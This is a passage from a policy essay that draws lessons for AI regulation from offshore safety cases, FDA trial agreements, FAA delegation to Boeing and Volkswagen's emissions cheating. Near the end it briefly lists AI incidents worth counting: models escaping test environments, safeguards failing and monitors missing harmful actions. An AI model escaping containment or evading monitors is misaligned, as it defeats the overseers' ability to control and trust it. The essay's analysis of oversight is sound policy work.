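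Cullen concluded that detailed rules about equipment weren't enough. He recommended that each operator identify how its own platform could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Regulations in 1992 required operators to present this argument in a safety case, the approach some people now propose for AI. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its case. Britain also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

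Britain hasn't had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, and the number of serious oil and gas leaks fell substantially between the 1990s and the 2010s. Leaks are a useful measure because they happen often enough to show a trend and any of them might cause an explosion. But the full record began only in 1992, so there is no similar record from before the reform to compare it with, and operators report the leaks themselves. Production also declined, equipment improved, and the industry had good reason to be more careful after Piper Alpha whatever the law said. The figures are consistent with safety cases working, but they can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of a new regulator or the disaster itself.

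A safety case can also fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently helped produce a safety case for the aircraft, but an official review found that the safety case had missed the danger. People had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

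The United States considered the British approach after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, which killed 11 workers and released oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. American offshore rules were mostly prescriptive, but companies wrote some plans themselves. BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf listed walruses among the animals that might need protection, although no walruses live there. The federal agency in charge had approved the plan. It also leased drilling areas and collected the revenue, which gave it a reason to keep oil production going.

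The presidential commission on the disaster recommended adding requirements similar to Britain's to the existing rules. Critics objected that safety cases would be confidential, that "reasonably practicable" gave companies too much room to reject costly precautions, and that American regulators didn't have enough skilled staff to challenge what companies wrote. The government broke up the agency and required operators to run safety management programmes, and later to have accredited outside auditors check them, but it didn't adopt the full British system. The objection about staff is especially relevant to AI. The agency had failed to notice that a plan for the Gulf of Mexico mentioned walruses, and a regulator with as little expertise in AI would fail to notice that a developer had done too little elicitation.

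### Agreeing a drug trial before it starts

Drug companies design the trials of their own drugs, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results are good enough. A company can ask the FDA to agree to the design of an important trial beforehand, through a procedure called special protocol assessment. The company submits specific questions and its trial plan, including what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days.

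An agreement commits both sides. The company can't easily switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the data. The FDA can't reject a design it has accepted just because it changed its mind, but it can withdraw from the agreement if it identifies a substantial scientific problem after the trial has begun. Even a successful trial doesn't guarantee approval, since the FDA still has to consider everything known about the drug.

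The FDA has used the exception for new science. It had agreed to a trial of Vascepa, a drug derived from fish oil, which measured whether the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. It did, but by 2013 other studies had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides with drugs prevented heart attacks, and the FDA withdrew its agreement. The company, Amarin, later completed a much longer trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Vascepa reduced them, and in 2019 the FDA approved it for that purpose.

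The FDA turned out to be too pessimistic about the drug, and patients waited years for wider approval. But the agency was right that the original trial hadn't measured what mattered. AI testers have the same measurement problem with virology questions.

This procedure would suit AI better than most of the others. A developer could propose its tests, thresholds and elicitation methods to CAISI before training finished, and CAISI could agree to them or ask for changes. The developer would know what it had to show, and couldn't move a threshold after seeing the model's score. If a test proved misleading, CAISI could reopen the agreement by explaining the scientific reason in writing. That would have helped with the DNA test that Anthropic has come to distrust.

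The FDA also benefits from having the burden of proof on the company. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe. She didn't know at the time that it caused severe birth defects, but she could hold it back because the company's evidence was inadequate.

The comparison with AI is weaker on measurement. A drug trial gives some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, then compares the outcomes. No similar trial could measure whether an AI model makes pandemics more likely. Even drug trials often miss rare harms, so the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approving them. It has thousands of staff for its work on drugs, and fees from drug companies pay for many of them. CAISI would need similar staffing and funding on a smaller scale before it could review plans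 within 45 days, and even that might be too slow for AI developers.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't itself carry out all the tests on a new aircraft. It sets safety rules, the manufacturer proposes how to show that an aircraft meets them, and the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees check the results on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50.

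The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set it off on a Lion Air flight, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, increasing the furthest it could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser at a time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation regulators found that information about the system had reached the FAA in fragments, so its staff didn't fully understand what the final version did. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

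A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had also wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and answered the question said they had perceived undue pressure.

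Delegation can work. The FAA has used it for decades, during which flying has become extremely safe, and the manufacturer's engineers often know more about an aircraft than any official could. It was dangerous here because the employees doing the checking depended on Boeing for their careers, and the FAA didn't know enough to recognise which of their decisions it should have made itself. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, giving the FAA a say over which employees may act for it, and penalising companies that interfere with them.

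The FAA also failed to act on a clear warning. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

An AI company's internal compliance group, of the kind Braithwaite proposed, would be in much the same position as Boeing's employees. The lesson about changes during development also applies. A developer might show a regulator an early version of a model, then train it further or give it better tools, and submit paperwork that still describes the early version. An aircraft design usually stays the same for years after approval, but a frontier model may have a successor within months, which would give a regulator less time to discover that it had misunderstood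 the model.

### What the reviewers lacked

Banks wrote their own models and governments wrote the car test, but both produced numbers that became or stayed too favourable to the companies, so who wrote the test doesn't explain these failures very well. In both cases, the company knew how its score would affect its costs, and the reviewer relied mainly on that score.

Some reviewers lacked expertise, or the time to use it. The inspection of Piper Alpha was superficial, and the American offshore agency approved a plan that anyone familiar with the Gulf should have questioned. German supervisors had relevant skills but far too many models to check. The FDA does better largely because it has enough specialists to argue with a company about its trial and examine the data afterwards. Boeing showed that expertise inside the company is a poor substitute unless the regulator also has access to it.

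Reviewers should also be independent, but independence doesn't guarantee that they will find problems. Officials responsible for oil revenue shouldn't also decide whether drilling is safe, and an engineer who fails an employer's aircraft shouldn't have to fear losing a promotion. But the EPA had no financial stake in Volkswagen, and it still missed the company's emissions-cheating software for years. Behn and colleagues found no proof that banks had captured their supervisors, who may have been outmatched instead.

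The EPA missed the false results because it saw the cars mainly under test conditions. Outside researchers exposed them by measuring emissions on the road. For the banks, the comparable measures were actual defaults and interest rates. These figures were useful because the companies couldn't easily improve them just by preparing for the official test. A reviewer of AI companies would want several such figures, including results from unannounced tests, records of how models behave in ordinary use, and scores on similar tests that developers have a commercial reason to do well on.

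AI reviewers will have less to observe than bank supervisors did, because loans default every day and AI catastrophes should be very rare. Counting smaller events that could lead to a disaster, as Britain does with oil leaks, could partly solve this problem. For AI, these events might include models escaping their test environments, safeguards failing against determined users, and monitors missing a harmful action. American agencies made a start in October 2026 by publishing definitions of control incidents and near misses. But a rising count could mean either more danger or more honest reporting. Companies therefore shouldn't be punished merely for reporting more incidents, and someone outside the companies needs access to the underlying records.

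Flawed tests can also take years to detect and replace. Volkswagen sold its cars for about seven years before it admitted that their software cheated emissions tests, and European officials took eight years to start replacing a test that had become steadily less realistic. If an AI regulator took that long to discover that a test was misleading, developers would have replaced the approved models many times over.
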